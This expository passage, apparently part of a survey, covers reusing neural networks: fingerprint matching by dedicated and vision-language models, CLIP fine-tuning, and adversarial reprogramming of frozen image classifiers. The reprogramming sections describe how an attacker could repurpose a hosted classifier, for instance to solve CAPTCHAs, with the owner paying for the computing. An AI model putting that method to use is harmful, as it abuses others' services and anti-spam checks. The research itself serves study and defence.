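The structure of the data mattered more than its subject. Singh and colleagues replaced the characters with the number vectors that a language model uses for pieces of words, and in-context learning again faded wherever it appeared. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield gave their transformers random vectors, not images. Chan, Santoro and colleagues used the same characters in all their main experiments, but in-context learning did not emerge with random sequences or few characters. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) applies the idea to text, redefining burstiness as how often a pattern recurs in the context and how reliably the same item follows it.

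None of these Omniglot networks acquired any language. Their training data contained pictures and numbers but no sentences, and they could output only a number from training. The labels 0 and 1 in the in-context test had also appeared in training. Chan, Santoro and colleagues point out that they never tested new labels, which would have required changes to the model.

The experiments also don't show an existing recogniser gaining a new ability. The researchers trained the main networks from scratch on sequences designed for the purpose, and a digit classifier that takes one image at a time can't also take in labelled examples. By Chollet's distinctions, the skill goes a little beyond reading new drawings of known characters, since the network can handle characters it has never seen. But the task was the same in training and in the test: labelling the last picture in a row where the others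 already have labels.

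## Fingerprint matchers, and general models set to match fingerprints

The Omniglot networks could label characters that were not in their training data because their task was to compare pictures. Fingerprint matchers also work by comparison. A phone or police database has to handle fingers outside the training data, so a network with one output for each known finger would be of little use. In Chollet's terms, a matcher still generalises only locally, since every new case is another pair of prints.

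Researchers have tried to extend what fingerprint matchers can do, for instance by training them to link different fingers of one person. Others have started with general models, either asking them to match fingerprints or specialising one for biometrics, the identification of people by their bodies.

### From ridge endings to learned vectors

A traditional matcher records the position of each minutia (a ridge ending or fork) and the direction of the ridge there. It then looks for an arrangement of points that both prints share, allowing for differences in the finger's position and angle. Two prints of the same finger rarely give the same set of points, because smudges hide some and noise creates false ones. The matcher uses only the features that experts chose in advance.

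Learned matchers such as DeepPrint compare fixed-length vectors instead, often by the distance between them. If both vectors a and b have length 1, then

$$\lVert a-b\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,a^{\mathsf T}b$$

so a small distance means the same thing as a high value of the cosine score that DeepPrint uses. Oblak, Haraksim and Peer (2026), in *AFID*, put the gain in speed over comparing minutiae at orders of magnitude, which matters when a police search covers millions of prints.

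Their own system, also called AFID, is a network with about 28 million weights that turns an image into such a vector, made up of 768 numbers. The researchers trained it to classify images by identity, using about 150,000 identity labels. The training objective also included a margin between identities, which packs the vectors of each finger closely together. After training, they removed the output layer. The matcher doesn't need a new one, as a digit classifier would, because it compares fingerprints by the distance between their vectors.

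A digit classifier gives confident answers about random noise, and a fingerprint matcher has a similar problem. AFID's network produces a vector of 768 numbers for any picture, and the vector's length is used to estimate how usable the print is. Pictures without ridges could distort this estimate, so the researchers added blank images and synthetic pictures of everyday objects to the training data and pushed the length of their vectors towards 5, below the minimum of 10 for real prints.

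Developers can also train a matcher to compare two kinds of image. *Ridgeformer* (2025) describes a network that does this by placing contactless images of fingers and ordinary pressed prints in the same space.

### How to count a matcher's errors

*Topological summaries of fingerprint ridge patterns carry identity information* (2026) sets out the usual measures of a matcher's errors. The false accept rate is the share of different-finger pairs that the system wrongly accepts, and the false reject rate is the share of same-finger pairs that it wrongly rejects. Raising the threshold on the matcher's score lowers the false accept rate and raises the false reject rate. The equal error rate is the value of both rates at the threshold where they are equal.

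Suppose three same-finger pairs score 90, 70 and 40, and four different-finger pairs score 60, 30, 20 and 10. With a threshold of 50, the system rejects one of the three true pairs and accepts one of the four false ones. The area under the curve, or AUC, summarizes performance across all possible thresholds as the chance that a randomly chosen true pair scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Here the true pair scores higher in 11 of the 12 possible combinations (the exception is 40 against 60), so the AUC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The digit classifier that scored real digits above printed letters about 85 times in 100 had an AUC of about 0.85.

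Police and border agencies can tolerate very few false accepts, so they need strict thresholds. At those thresholds, a system with a high AUC may still reject many true pairs.

The people in the test also have to be different from those in the training data. Otherwise a network could learn particular fingers and then recognise new prints of them, which would make it look better at matching than it is.

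### Prints from different fingers of one person

Matchers normally work only when both prints come from the same finger. Guo, Ray and colleagues (2024) asked in *Unveiling intra-person fingerprint similarity via deep contrastive learning* whether a network could tell that prints from two different fingers, such as a right index finger and a left little finger, belong to one person.

They used twin networks, which means that one network with one set of weights processes both prints. It turns each print into 512 numbers, scaled to length 1, and the system predicts "same person" if the distance between the two vectors falls below a threshold. Training used three prints at a time: an anchor a, a print p from the same person, and a print n from somebody else. With d as the distance, the loss is

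$$L = \max\{d(a,p) - d(a,n) + 0.2,\; 0\}$$

If p lies at distance 0.7 from the anchor and n at 0.8, the loss is 0.1, and training pulls p closer and pushes n away until the gap reaches 0.2. Face recognition systems use the same formula. An ordinary fingerprint matcher requires p to be another print of the same finger, but the researchers let p come from any of that person's fingers. A feature that distinguishes one person's fingers from each other therefore helps an ordinary matcher but hurts this one.

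Training had two stages. The first used 525,000 synthetic prints of 35,000 invented people, each with only one finger, so it taught ordinary same-finger matching. The second used 53,315 prints from 927 real people with several fingers each. The researchers then tested the network on three groups of people it had never seen:

- 20 people, with 2,746 prints, from a NIST collection that also supplied training data
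- 90 people, with 1,787 prints, from a second collection of that kind
- 23 people, with 3,170 prints, from a collection that the researchers had not used in training at all

Half of the test pairs came from one person and half from two people. The two prints in a pair always came from different fingers and from different capture sessions or scanners, so that the network could not succeed by recognising the scanner. The researchers also found one person who appeared in two of the collections and removed that person's prints.

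On all three test sets, prints from the same person were closer together on average than prints from different people, and the AUC was well above 0.5. The effect was weakest on the 23 people from the separate collection, which is the best test of whether the result holds outside the training data. Peak accuracy on a single pair was 77%, compared with 50% for guessing, according to Prisco's *Are fingerprints unique?* (CNN, January 2024).

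In one variation, the researchers left out the synthetic prints so they could compare particular fingers fairly, and trained only on prints from several fingers of each real person. The network still found a resemblance between every pair of fingers, even across hands. So the new ability came from training on pairs labelled by person, and the network did not first need to learn to match prints of the same finger.

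### What the network used

To find the source of the resemblance, Guo and colleagues trained the same design on simplified versions of the prints from one NIST collection, using 160 people for training and 20 for testing. Black-and-white ridge patterns worked almost as well as the original images, so the network probably didn't rely on brightness or background. Maps showing only the direction of the ridges did almost as well, and much better than maps of ridge density. Maps of the minutiae did only slightly better than guessing.

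The researchers' explanation is that minutiae are peculiar to a single print, which makes them excellent for identifying a finger but nearly useless for linking it to the same person's other nine. Ridge direction near the centre of the print provided most of the useful information, and the network relied most on places where the direction changes quickly. A system that kept only minutiae, as traditional ones do, would therefore have had almost no information for linking different fingers.

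### The objections of forensic scientists

Several journals rejected the work before *Science Advances* published it. Christophe Champod, a professor of forensic science at the University of Lausanne, told Prisco that examiners had known about the correlation between the prints of a person's different fingers since they worked by hand, and called the affair "a tempest in a teacup". Guo replied that nobody had measured or used the resemblance to this degree, and that the team was the first to point to ridge direction at the centre of the print and to attempt automated matching across fingers.

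Part of this disagreement is about what was already known. Champod was talking about general patterns, such as loops and whorls, which are more alike across one person's fingers than between people. Guo and colleagues accept that the network uses these patterns, but they found many correctly matched pairs in which the two fingers had different patterns, so pattern type alone doesn't explain the result.

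Simon Cole, a criminologist at the University of California, Irvine, objected to the headline that fingerprints are not unique. Prints can be similar without any two being exactly alike, and examiners have always known that they are similar. He is right, and his objection doesn't conflict with the experiment, which measured resemblance between fingers and did not find two identical prints.

Cole also doubted the method's practical use, because police normally record all ten fingers and would seldom need to link one finger to another. Guo and colleagues had estimated that, with two prints from each of two crime scenes, the method could cut a list of 1,000 suspects to about 40. A single comparison would narrow the list much less. At 77% accuracy, it would wrongly flag about 230 of 1,000 innocent people if errors were equally common for same-person and different-person pairs. In Live Science's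 *Forensic scientists have a new fingerprint-matching tool in their arsenal*, the criminalist Ralph Ristenbatt was more hopeful and thought the method might be useful later.

Champod also said in an interview for Duboust (2024), *Could AI improve forensics by finding similarities in fingerprints?*, that the researchers had not tested the partial and distorted marks that crime scenes usually provide. Guo agreed that smudged prints could cause problems. According to the researchers' paper, many of the failures were on low-quality images, accuracy is markedly below that of same-finger matchers, and the system should not serve as deciding evidence in court.

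The evidence that some resemblance exists has since become stronger, although the size of the effect is still uncertain. *Bi-Encoder Contrastive Learning for Fingerprint and Iris Biometrics* (Lis et al., 2025), which shares two authors with the original study, repeated the experiment with 274 people and about 100,000 prints. It again found a signal, but its AUC was lower than the best earlier one. The new study had about a third as many participants and did not train on synthetic prints first, and either difference could explain the gap.

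### How far print features stretch

So and colleagues also trained networks on irises and on iris-fingerprint pairs. The AUC reached 0.91 for matching the left and right irises of one person, although iris researchers had generally assumed the two were unrelated. For matching a fingerprint to an iris, it was only slightly above chance. Starting that network from the ones already trained on prints and on irises did not produce a useful matcher either. Fingerprints and irises may be almost unrelated, or 274 people may be too few to reveal a relation.

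Reuse works better within fingerprints. Oblak and colleagues trained AFID's network to tell identities apart, froze it, and then trained small additional networks on its features. These networks marked minutiae, ridge direction and the area of the image containing a print about as well as systems built for those jobs. Another added network predicted how useful a print would be to a matcher, and its predictions also held for matchers other than AFID.

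This approach adds new outputs to frozen features, and all of these outputs still describe fingerprints. It needed about 5,000 labels for the ridge features and 1,000 for quality, far fewer than the original training. The first stage used no minutiae labels, so training on identity alone evidently preserved a good deal of fine detail. The added networks may explain part of the result, since a new output layer could recognise some letters even from random features in the experiments of Cireşan and colleagues.

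### General models asked to compare prints

Vision-language models, by contrast, can already process pictures and instructions without having been built for fingerprints. In *SLAPBench*, Pyakurel and Murshed (2026) tested five of them on "slap" prints, made by pressing the four fingers of one hand on a scanner at once. Border and immigration officials use such prints to check identity.

The prints came from 88 people in a NIST collection. For each hand, the researchers paired every person with every other person, which gives 3,828 false pairs per hand and 7,656 in all. Each person also contributed one true pair per hand, which adds 176. Only about 2% of the 7,832 pairs are true, so accuracy is not very informative here, since always answering "different people" would be right 97.8% of the time.

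The researchers asked about each pair in three ways: a plain yes-or-no question, the same question after a short explanation of how slap prints work, and a request for a score from 0 (certainly different people) to 100 (certainly the same). They ran all the tests in June 2026. The last column of the table gives the share of same-person pairs that a model accepted when its score threshold was set to accept only 0.1% of different-person pairs, a common target for border checks.

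| Model | False accepts, plain question | False accepts, with explanation | AUC from scores | True pairs accepted at 0.1% false accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.2% | 50.9% | 0.953 | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 26.5% | 98.9% | 1.000 | 100.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.4% | 100.0% | 0.837 | 23.3% |
| InternVL3-8B | 72.3% | 100.0% | 0.590 | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.6% | 100.0% | 0.567 | 0.0% |

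Claude Opus 4.8, from Anthropic, gave the best yes-or-no answers, but it still accepted about 1,550 pairs of prints from different people as matches. Every model did worse when given the explanation that the same person's prints differ slightly from one scan to the next, and the four open models then accepted nearly every pair. Pyakurel and Murshed suggest that the explanation led the models to treat any difference as normal. Asking for a score instead removed that problem, though two of the models were still close to guessing.

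The wording of a question can shift a general model's threshold enormously, a weakness that a dedicated matcher doesn't have, but the same flexibility let these models attempt the task at all.

Pyakurel and Murshed compared the general models only with one another and left dedicated matchers to future work. Results from other tests suggest that dedicated matchers are much more accurate. Guo and colleagues describe same-finger matching as already solved, and Claude's 20.2% is more than 140 times the false accept rate of the dedicated matcher used on the children's prints. Dedicated systems do have trouble with the harder job of finding the source of a smudged crime-scene mark in a large collection. AFID put the right print first for 67.6% of the marks in one NIST collection and 54.9% in another. A system that also uses minutiae reached 84.1% on the first collection.

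Low image resolution may have limited the general models' performance. The researchers shrank each image to 448 by 448 pixels, which left about 110 pixels of width for each finger, while AFID uses 768 by 768 pixels for a single print. With so few pixels per finger, the general models may have had to rely more on the shape and spacing of the fingers than on minutiae.

An earlier benchmark, FPBench, tested 20 such models on eight single-finger tasks. Pyakurel and Murshed report that some models in FPBench, too, answered "same person" regardless of the pair, and that fine-tuning on fingerprints improved scores by 7% to 39%.

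### A perfect score that the researchers distrust

When asked for scores, Qwen3-VL-8B separated true pairs from false ones perfectly, giving exactly 100 to all 176 true pairs and no more than 95 to any false one. Pyakurel and Murshed don't accept this as evidence that the model can match fingerprints, because of how they had to build the pairs.

The collection holds only one slap scan per hand for each person, stored at 1,000 pixels per inch and again as a reduced copy at 500. A true pair therefore consisted of a scan and its reduced copy, while both images in a false pair were at 500. A model could have scored perfectly by using the difference in resolution, without comparing the ridges.

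The researchers tested whether the model was relying on resolution by rebuilding the false pairs for the right hand, so that they too had one image at each resolution. The score stayed perfect and the average for false pairs barely moved, from 65.6 to 65.3, so resolution was not the cue. The model may still have been detecting that the two images in a true pair were nearly identical, and no rearrangement of this collection can rule that out. When a person presses the same hand on a scanner twice, the pressure and position change and the skin stretches differently. A true pair in SLAPBench has none of that variation, so a program that subtracted one image from the other might also have done well.

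Claude's AUC of 0.953 needs the same caution, because its true pairs were just as artificial as Qwen3-VL's. The figure probably overstates how well it would match two separate scans. Claude's scores were more graded than Qwen3-VL's, with nine different values on true pairs and 48 on false ones, which looks more like weighing evidence. But it still missed 43% of these easy true pairs at the strict threshold.

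### What a general model loses when it specialises

If general models match prints poorly, an obvious remedy is to train them for the job. *Trade-offs in Cross-Domain Generalization of Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Biometric Applications* (Chettaoui, Damer and Boutros, 2025) measures how much general ability a model loses through such training, using faces instead of fingerprints. It compares CLIP, which learned from captions to match pictures with text, with three published versions fine-tuned for biometrics. The first recognises faces, the second detects "morphs" (images that blend two people's faces), and the third detects attempts to fool a camera with a photograph or a mask.

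All three versions used a light form of fine-tuning called LoRA. It freezes each original table of weights W₀ and trains two much smaller tables, B and A, whose product is added to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

The face version was trained on 4 million images of 200,000 people. On a hard face-matching test, at a false accept rate of 1 in 10,000, it accepted 93.40% of the true pairs, compared with 44.69% for the original CLIP. Chettaoui and colleagues then tested both models on ordinary picture tasks, first zero-shot, using written category names, and then with a new output layer on the frozen features. The table gives accuracy for the larger of the two CLIP sizes they tested.

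| Task | CLIP, category names | Face version, category names | CLIP, new output layer | Face version, new output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs (ImageNetV2) | 69.84% | 51.63% | – | – |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 76.36% | 65.95% | 99.02% | 98.84% |
| Sentences shown as images | 68.92% | 67.11% | 80.50% | 78.31% |
| Country where a photograph was taken | 31.86% | 16.16% | 37.15% | 23.15% |
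| Average of all tasks | 69.67% | 56.66% | 84.96% | 80.77% |

With category names, the face version lost 18 points on everyday photographs and 10 on digits. A new output layer recovered almost all of the loss on digits, so the features still contained the information needed to read digits. The earlier drop most likely happened because fine-tuning changed CLIP's image network but not its text network, so the two no longer matched as well. Digits are an easy test, though, and the face version was still 14 points worse at naming the country in a photograph with a new output layer.

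Accuracy changed least on sentences shown as images. The task has only two possible answers, so guessing would be right about half the time. The original CLIP was not far above that when it used category names, so its accuracy had less room to fall than on photographs.

The two versions that detect fakes lost almost no accuracy. With category names, the morph detector averaged 69.27% and the detector for photographs and masks averaged 69.44%, against 69.67% for the original. Chettaoui and colleagues link this to the difficulty of the task, since learning to tell 200,000 people apart changes a model far more than learning to answer a yes-or-no question. The amount of training data may also matter, because the morph detector trained on only 40,000 images. The larger CLIP kept 81% of its average accuracy after face training, while the smaller one kept 69%.

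Face training also damaged skills that involve faces. The equal error rate for detecting morphs rose from 12.13% in the original CLIP to 49.71% in the face version, which is about chance. The AUC for spotting fakes made with photographs or masks fell from 0.75 to 0.51, also close to chance. A face recogniser has to give nearly the same vector to every picture of one person, whatever the lighting or camera, and training it to do so may well remove the small irregularities that reveal a fake.

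## Image classifiers made to count shapes and sort text

Chettaoui and colleagues started from a broad image model and measured how much it lost as it specialised. Most attempts at reuse instead adapt a narrow image classifier to a new job, usually starting with a network trained on ImageNet to sort photographs into 1,000 categories such as "ostrich" and "white shark". Engineers can give such a network a new output layer. They have also used a stricter method called reprogramming, which leaves every weight frozen, to make ImageNet classifiers count squares, read digits and sort film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. It is harder to say how much of that ability came from the classifier, particularly for the reviews.

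### Features that carry over

Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, summarised the evidence on ordinary transfer before testing the stricter method. The first layers of image networks tend to develop similar filters that respond to edges or stripes at particular angles. These filters appear in networks trained on different sets of pictures, and even in networks trained without labels. In 2014 two groups, Razavian et al. and Donahue et al., reused a network trained on one visual task for other visual tasks by fitting a simple linear classifier to its features.

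Nearly every picture contains edges, so the early filters are widely useful. How well the rest of the network transfers to a new task depends on what the first task required, as Cireşan and colleagues found with Chinese and Latin characters.

By 2021, CLIP had become a stronger source of features than ImageNet classifiers, but researchers still use ImageNet classifiers for reprogramming. *Endowing Visual Reprogramming with Adversarial Robustness* (Zhou, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of making one recognise traffic signs without retraining it.

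### A learned frame around a small picture

Reprogramming needs an encoding h for the new input and a rule g for rereading the frozen classifier's answers. Elsayed and colleagues used a very simple h. They put a small picture in the middle of a large one and filled the border with a learned pattern:

$$P = \tanh(W \odot M), \qquad X_{\text{adv}} = \tilde{X} + P$$

X̃ is the large image with the small picture at its centre and nothing around it. W holds one learned number for each pixel and colour. M is 0 at the centre and 1 elsewhere, so multiplying W by M entry by entry (⊙) keeps the learned pattern off the small picture. The tanh function keeps every value between −1 and 1, the classifier's input range. For a 28 by 28 pixel digit in a 299 by 299 image, the border has 265,851 numbers to learn.

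The same border P goes around every picture, so it acts like a program for the new task. The researchers defined g by hand, matching the first ten ImageNet labels to the ten possible answers. In the counting task, "white shark" meant three squares and "ostrich" meant ten.

Training lowers the loss

$$L = -\ln p(\text{label that stands for } y \mid X_{\text{adv}}) + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

where y is the correct answer and the second term discourages large values of W, which reduces overfitting. The training signal passes back through all the layers of the frozen network, but only W changes.

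Elsayed and colleagues presented this as a security problem, which is why they called it adversarial. Once the border exists, an attacker only has to add it to each picture and look up what the returned label means, so the classifier's owner pays for nearly all the computing. For instance, an attacker might use a photo service to solve the picture puzzles that websites use to block spam accounts.

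The researchers reprogrammed six ImageNet networks, training a separate border for each network and task.

| New task | Accuracy across the six networks |
|---|---|
| Counting squares, from 1 to 10 | 97.6% to 99.99% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.0% to 97.5% |
| The same digits with their pixels shuffled | 96.8% to 97.2% |
| Small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) | 58.6% to 69.1% |

Counting is easier here than it sounds. Each picture was 36 by 36 pixels and had between one and ten identical squares, placed on a grid of 16 positions. If every square adds the same amount of brightness, the total brightness already reveals the number of squares n, and ten weighted sums can turn it into an answer. The scores

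$$z_k = kn - \frac{k^2}{2}$$

are highest at k = n. With three squares, for example, the scores for 2, 3 and 4 are 4, 4.5 and 4. A classifier needs no concept of a square for this, so the result shows that a border can redirect an ImageNet network but not that the network can count objects in general.

### Why a border can change the task

Adding a fixed pattern to the edge of a picture seems too weak to give a network a new job. For a purely linear model, it is. Suppose the model's score is a weighted sum, with weights v for the small picture x and weights u for the border θ:

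$$\text{score} = v^{\mathsf T}x + u^{\mathsf T}\theta$$

For any given border, the second term is the same for every picture. It can push the model towards one answer, but it can't change v, which determines how the picture affects the model's output.

Neural networks are not linear. Many use units that output max(0, s), meaning that they pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into 0. A toy network with two such units shows what a border can do:

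$$N(x, \theta) = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x-\theta)$$

With θ = 0, the output is 1 for both x = 1 and x = −1, so it doesn't distinguish the two inputs. With θ = 2, the second unit gives 0 for both inputs, and the output is 1 for x = 1 and 0 for x = −1. The weights are the same in both cases, but the border has switched off the second unit, which had made the two outputs equal.

Englert and Lazić (2022), in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, proved that this trick works on a large scale in two-layer networks of such units with random weights. For a given two-class task, some units help and the others hinder. Their program leaves the helpful units alone and pushes the others down by a fixed amount. Finding the program means solving one linear equation per unit, with one unknown per input value, which is possible if the network has no more units than input values. As the number of input values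 grows, the expected accuracy approaches 100%, under limits on how difficult the task may become.

The proof uses simple tasks with two classes. Each class has one typical pattern of plus and minus values, the two patterns are exact opposites, and each example is a noisy copy of one of them. Englert and Lazić took the idea for these patterns from MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or nearly white. The proof still matters for bigger networks because it shows that a frozen network can be useful without having learned anything.

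### How much the ImageNet training contributes

Elsayed and colleagues also tried to reprogram versions of the six designs that had random weights. Five got only 10% to 45% of the digits right, but the sixth, a 50-layer ResNet, reached 93.3%. The team concluded that the original task matters for reprogramming.

Elsayed and colleagues also tested the networks on digits whose pixels had been shuffled until no strokes or edges were left. The trained networks read these about as well as normal digits, and in some cases better. If they had been using their knowledge of shapes, shuffling should have lowered their accuracy. Elsayed and colleagues inferred that similarity between the old pictures and the new ones doesn't explain reprogramming, and suggested that trained networks might be easier to reprogram than random ones simply because their weights have a better scale.

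The results on CIFAR-10 also suggest that reprogramming carried over little of the networks' visual knowledge. The six networks put 76% to 80% of ImageNet photographs in the right category out of 1,000. Yet when reprogrammed to sort photographs into only ten classes, they did about as well as networks with no special design for images. Each small photograph filled only about 1% of the large image, which probably lowered their accuracy. Elsayed and colleagues could not tell whether a border is too limited for this task or whether a good one exists but is hard to find.

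Englert and Lazić tested the idea about scale. The networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which shift and rescale numbers to keep them in a workable range, using a mean and variance recorded during training. An untrained network has no recorded values, so standard software sets the mean to 0 and the variance to 1, which amounts to removing the layer. Englert and Lazić therefore passed 50 images of random noise through each untrained network to record sensible values, then froze everything.

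With this one change to the networks, and without training any weights, five of six designs correctly classified 89% to 92% of the digits, and the sixth classified 72%. Using Inception-v3, Elsayed and colleagues had reached 45.4% with an untrained network and 97.5% with one trained on ImageNet, while Englert and Lazić reached 90.2% with an untrained one. Part of the improvement may be because Englert and Lazić combined the images differently. They enlarged the digit to full size and blended it with the learned pattern, giving the digit 4.6% of the weight in the blend. Blending generally worked better than using the pattern as a border.

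So for digits, most of the accuracy comes from the network's design and the learned pattern, and ImageNet training adds perhaps five to ten points. But digits are an easy task, and Englert and Lazić left harder ones to future work. They also proved that training can reduce accuracy on new tasks. If a two-layer network trains for long enough on data whose two classes are very cleanly separated, all its active units end up pointing in one of two directions. This leaves little variety for a border to use, and accuracy on some new tasks falls to the level of guessing. They did not check whether this happens in large networks.

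### Sentences turned into pictures

If shuffled digits work, the new input may not have to be a picture. The difficulty is finding an encoding h that takes little compute but is not too weak. A powerful enough encoder could solve the task alone and leave the frozen network with nothing to do. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks* (2018), which redirected one text classifier to another text task, rules out a full translation network as the encoder because it would defeat the purpose. At the other extreme, replacing each word with a fixed substitute from the old vocabulary had limited success.

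In *Cross-modal Adversarial Reprogramming* (2021), Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues built an encoder that turns text into images for image classifiers. The encoder is a table that stores one small square picture, or patch, for each word in the vocabulary. Training adjusts the values in the patches. To encode a text, the program looks up each word's patch and lays the patches out in reading order.

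The classifier accepts images of 384 by 384 pixels. Each word is represented by a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, so an image has room for 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576 words. For the sentence "the food was not good", the patch for "the" goes in the top left corner and the patches for the other four words follow in order. Copies of a padding patch fill the remaining 571 places. The result looks like coloured noise, and the frozen classifier scores it for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, as it would a photograph.

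The categories then need new meanings. Neekhara and colleagues gave each answer ten ImageNet categories and took the highest score among them:

$$Z'_{\text{negative}} = \max_{i \,\in\, \text{negative group}} Z_i$$

To group the categories, the researchers ran the classifier on a blank image, ranked the categories by score, and assigned them to the answers in turn. Suppose the highest score is 6.3 in the negative group and 4.1 in the positive group. Softmax of these scores gives "negative" a probability of 90%. If the reviewer did dislike the food, the training penalty is −ln 0.90, or about 0.105, and the next adjustment slightly changes the patches of the five words and the padding to reduce it.

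Each word has the same patch in every sentence, whatever words surround it, so only the frozen classifier can take account of word order. Word order matters for pairs such as "the food was good, not bad" and "the food was bad, not good", which contain the same words but have opposite meanings. A method that only adds up the words has to give both the same answer.

The patches are still powerful because they contain many learned numbers. Each patch has 768, three colour values for each of its 256 pixels, so a vocabulary of 10,000 words would need about 7.7 million. A method that weights words separately for each answer needs only one number per word and answer.

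### Reviews and news stories

Neekhara and colleagues tested four image classifiers on four text tasks and two DNA tasks. For comparison, they trained several simpler systems from scratch. One counts words, giving more weight to rare ones, and ignores their order. Two are small neural networks that read the text in order. The most revealing control keeps the learned patches but removes the image classifier. It averages the patches of all the words in a text and feeds the average to a single linear layer.

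The table gives the results for EfficientNet, one of the four classifiers, with and without its ImageNet training.

| Task | Word counts | Patches without a classifier | Reprogrammed EfficientNet, trained | Reprogrammed EfficientNet, untrained | Best network trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, 2 answers | 92.50% | 89.86% | 93.47% | 52.97% | 95.94% |
| Film reviews, 2 answers | 88.52% | 87.75% | 87.26% | 50.26% | 90.02% |
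| News stories, 4 topics | 90.92% | 91.39% | 90.46% | 24.87% | 92.09% |
| Wikipedia abstracts, 14 topics | 97.12% | 97.01% | 96.77% | 19.61% | 98.09% |
| DNA splice sites, 3 answers | 51.42% | 50.41% | 92.04% | 50.20% | 93.26% |
| DNA and histone H3, 2 answers | 75.68% | 75.12% | 80.16% | 51.17% | 86.84% |

The fourth column shows a photograph classifier sorting news stories with 90% accuracy, but on three of the four text tasks the patches did slightly better without the classifier. Sorting film reviews and news stories mostly depends on individual words such as "awful" or "striker", and the patches can learn how strongly each word indicates a category. The classifier helped only on Yelp reviews, by about 3.6 points, and plain word counts closed most of that gap. The small networks trained from scratch did better than EfficientNet on all four text tasks.

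The vision transformer's results give a reason to doubt that photographs taught the EfficientNet something useful for text, despite the large gap between its trained and untrained versions. The transformer cuts an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words, and each word in the film and news tasks fills exactly one patch. It was the best of the four classifiers on five of the six tasks. Its untrained version, which had random weights, did about as well as the trained one on reviews and topics, and had the highest score of any reprogrammed network on film reviews.

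Untrained EfficientNet probably failed for a more mundane reason, which may be that its batch-normalisation layers had no recorded values to work with. The learned patches contain enough information to sort news stories with 91% accuracy, yet this network did no better than chance on the four topics, so the information was evidently not getting through. Vision transformers use a different kind of normalisation that does not need recorded values. Neither Neekhara and colleagues nor Englert and Lazić tested this explanation on text, and Englert and Lazić tested no vision transformers.

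### DNA, where word counts fail

The DNA tasks are a better test because the order of the four letters, or bases, carries the information. Counts of single bases can't distinguish ACGT from TGCA. In the splice task, the system must classify a sequence of 60 bases by whether it contains the start of an intron, the end of one, or neither. Introns are stretches that cells cut out when they copy a gene. Counting single bases gave 51% accuracy, and counting runs of up to three bases gave 72%.

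All four trained image classifiers did far better, scoring 92.0% to 95.3%. The vision transformer scored highest, beating both networks that Neekhara and colleagues had trained from scratch, which scored 93.3% and 83.9%. The task has only 2,700 training examples, which may have lowered those two networks' scores.

The learned part is also much smaller than for text. With only 60 bases to fit in, each patch could measure 48 by 48 pixels, so the four bases needed 27,648 learned numbers, not counting the padding. The frozen transformer has almost 87 million weights. Since each base has the same patch wherever it appears, the frozen image classifier had to combine the bases and take account of their order, even though the task has nothing to do with images.

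It is less certain whether a classifier needs its ImageNet training to sort DNA sequences. On the splice task, untrained ResNet and EfficientNet got about half of the sequences right, but untrained Inception reached 91.2%, against 95.1% for the trained version. This suggests that Inception's design accounts for much of its accuracy on the task. Neekhara and colleagues report, however, that the trained transformer did significantly better than the untrained one on both DNA tasks.

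Neekhara and colleagues conclude from the weak results without a trained classifier that one is essential for tasks that depend on a sequence's structure and meaning. Their control doesn't fully support this, because averaging the patches discards the order of the bases before the linear layer, so it would fail on any task where order matters. A fairer control would keep the order and be just as simple. For each of the three answers, it would have one weight for each of the four bases at each of the 60 positions, or 720 weights in total. If splice sites always fall in about the same place in the sequence, even this control might do well. The task needs information about position, which is a much weaker requirement than understanding what a sequence means.

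On the other DNA task, the system has to predict whether a stretch of 500 bases wraps around a protein called histone H3. The best reprogrammed classifier, again the transformer, reached 82.6%, slightly better than the 78.9% from counting runs of up to three bases. A network trained from scratch reached 86.8%.

### Fourteen topics from three labels

In most of these experiments the old task had far more categories than the new one. Neekhara and colleagues also tried the reverse, allowing themselves the probabilities of only a few ImageNet categories. They then trained a small table θ′ to turn those probabilities into scores for the new answers:

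$$Z'(t) = \theta' \, \mathrm{softmax}(Z(h(t)))$$

Using only three ImageNet categories and a table of 42 numbers, the reprogrammed transformer sorted Wikipedia abstracts into 14 topics with 96.3% accuracy. With ten categories it reached 98.0%, about the same as the best network trained from scratch. Three probabilities that add up to one correspond to a point in a triangle, so training the patches amounts to sending each topic to its own part of the triangle, and the table then converts the point's position into a topic. The other three classifiers could also sort the abstracts, though two of them reached only 83% to 84% accuracy with three categories.

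This shows that the original meanings of the labels don't matter, and that a narrow set of outputs is less of a limitation than it seems. The test is a little generous, since the classifier had learned to tell all 1,000 categories apart and the researchers only restricted which outputs they used.

### What the method leaves out

A reprogrammed classifier still picks one answer from a list an engineer wrote beforehand. It can label a review negative, but it can't explain why or reply to the reviewer. Each task needed its own patches and labelled examples, from 2,700 for the splice task to 560,000 for Yelp reviews. Nothing in the news program helps with the review program, apart from the frozen network that both use.

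With the patches, an attacker needs little computation, but the whole process still takes a lot. Looking up the patches for a 500-word text took 7.9 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 161.5 for one of the small text networks. The 7.9 milliseconds don't include running the image classifier, which is far larger than the text network.

Elsayed and colleagues thought recurrent networks might go further. Some of these, particularly those with attention or a memory, can in principle carry out any computation. An attacker who found inputs that made such a network do a few basic operations, such as adding one to a counter or changing where it looks when the counter reaches zero, could combine them into longer programs. They did not test this idea. It doesn't apply to an image classifier, which passes each picture through a fixed number of layers and stops, whereas a speech recogniser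 that takes a text prompt produces its output one piece at a time.

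## Speech recognisers prompted to translate and answer questions

Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, takes a text prompt along with a recording. OpenAI trained it to transcribe speech in many languages and to translate speech into English. Other researchers then changed only the prompt, not the model's weights, and got Whisper to translate from English into other languages, transcribe conversations that mix two languages, identify sounds and answer yes-or-no questions about a recording. It did some of these tasks nearly as well as specially trained systems and others barely better than guessing.

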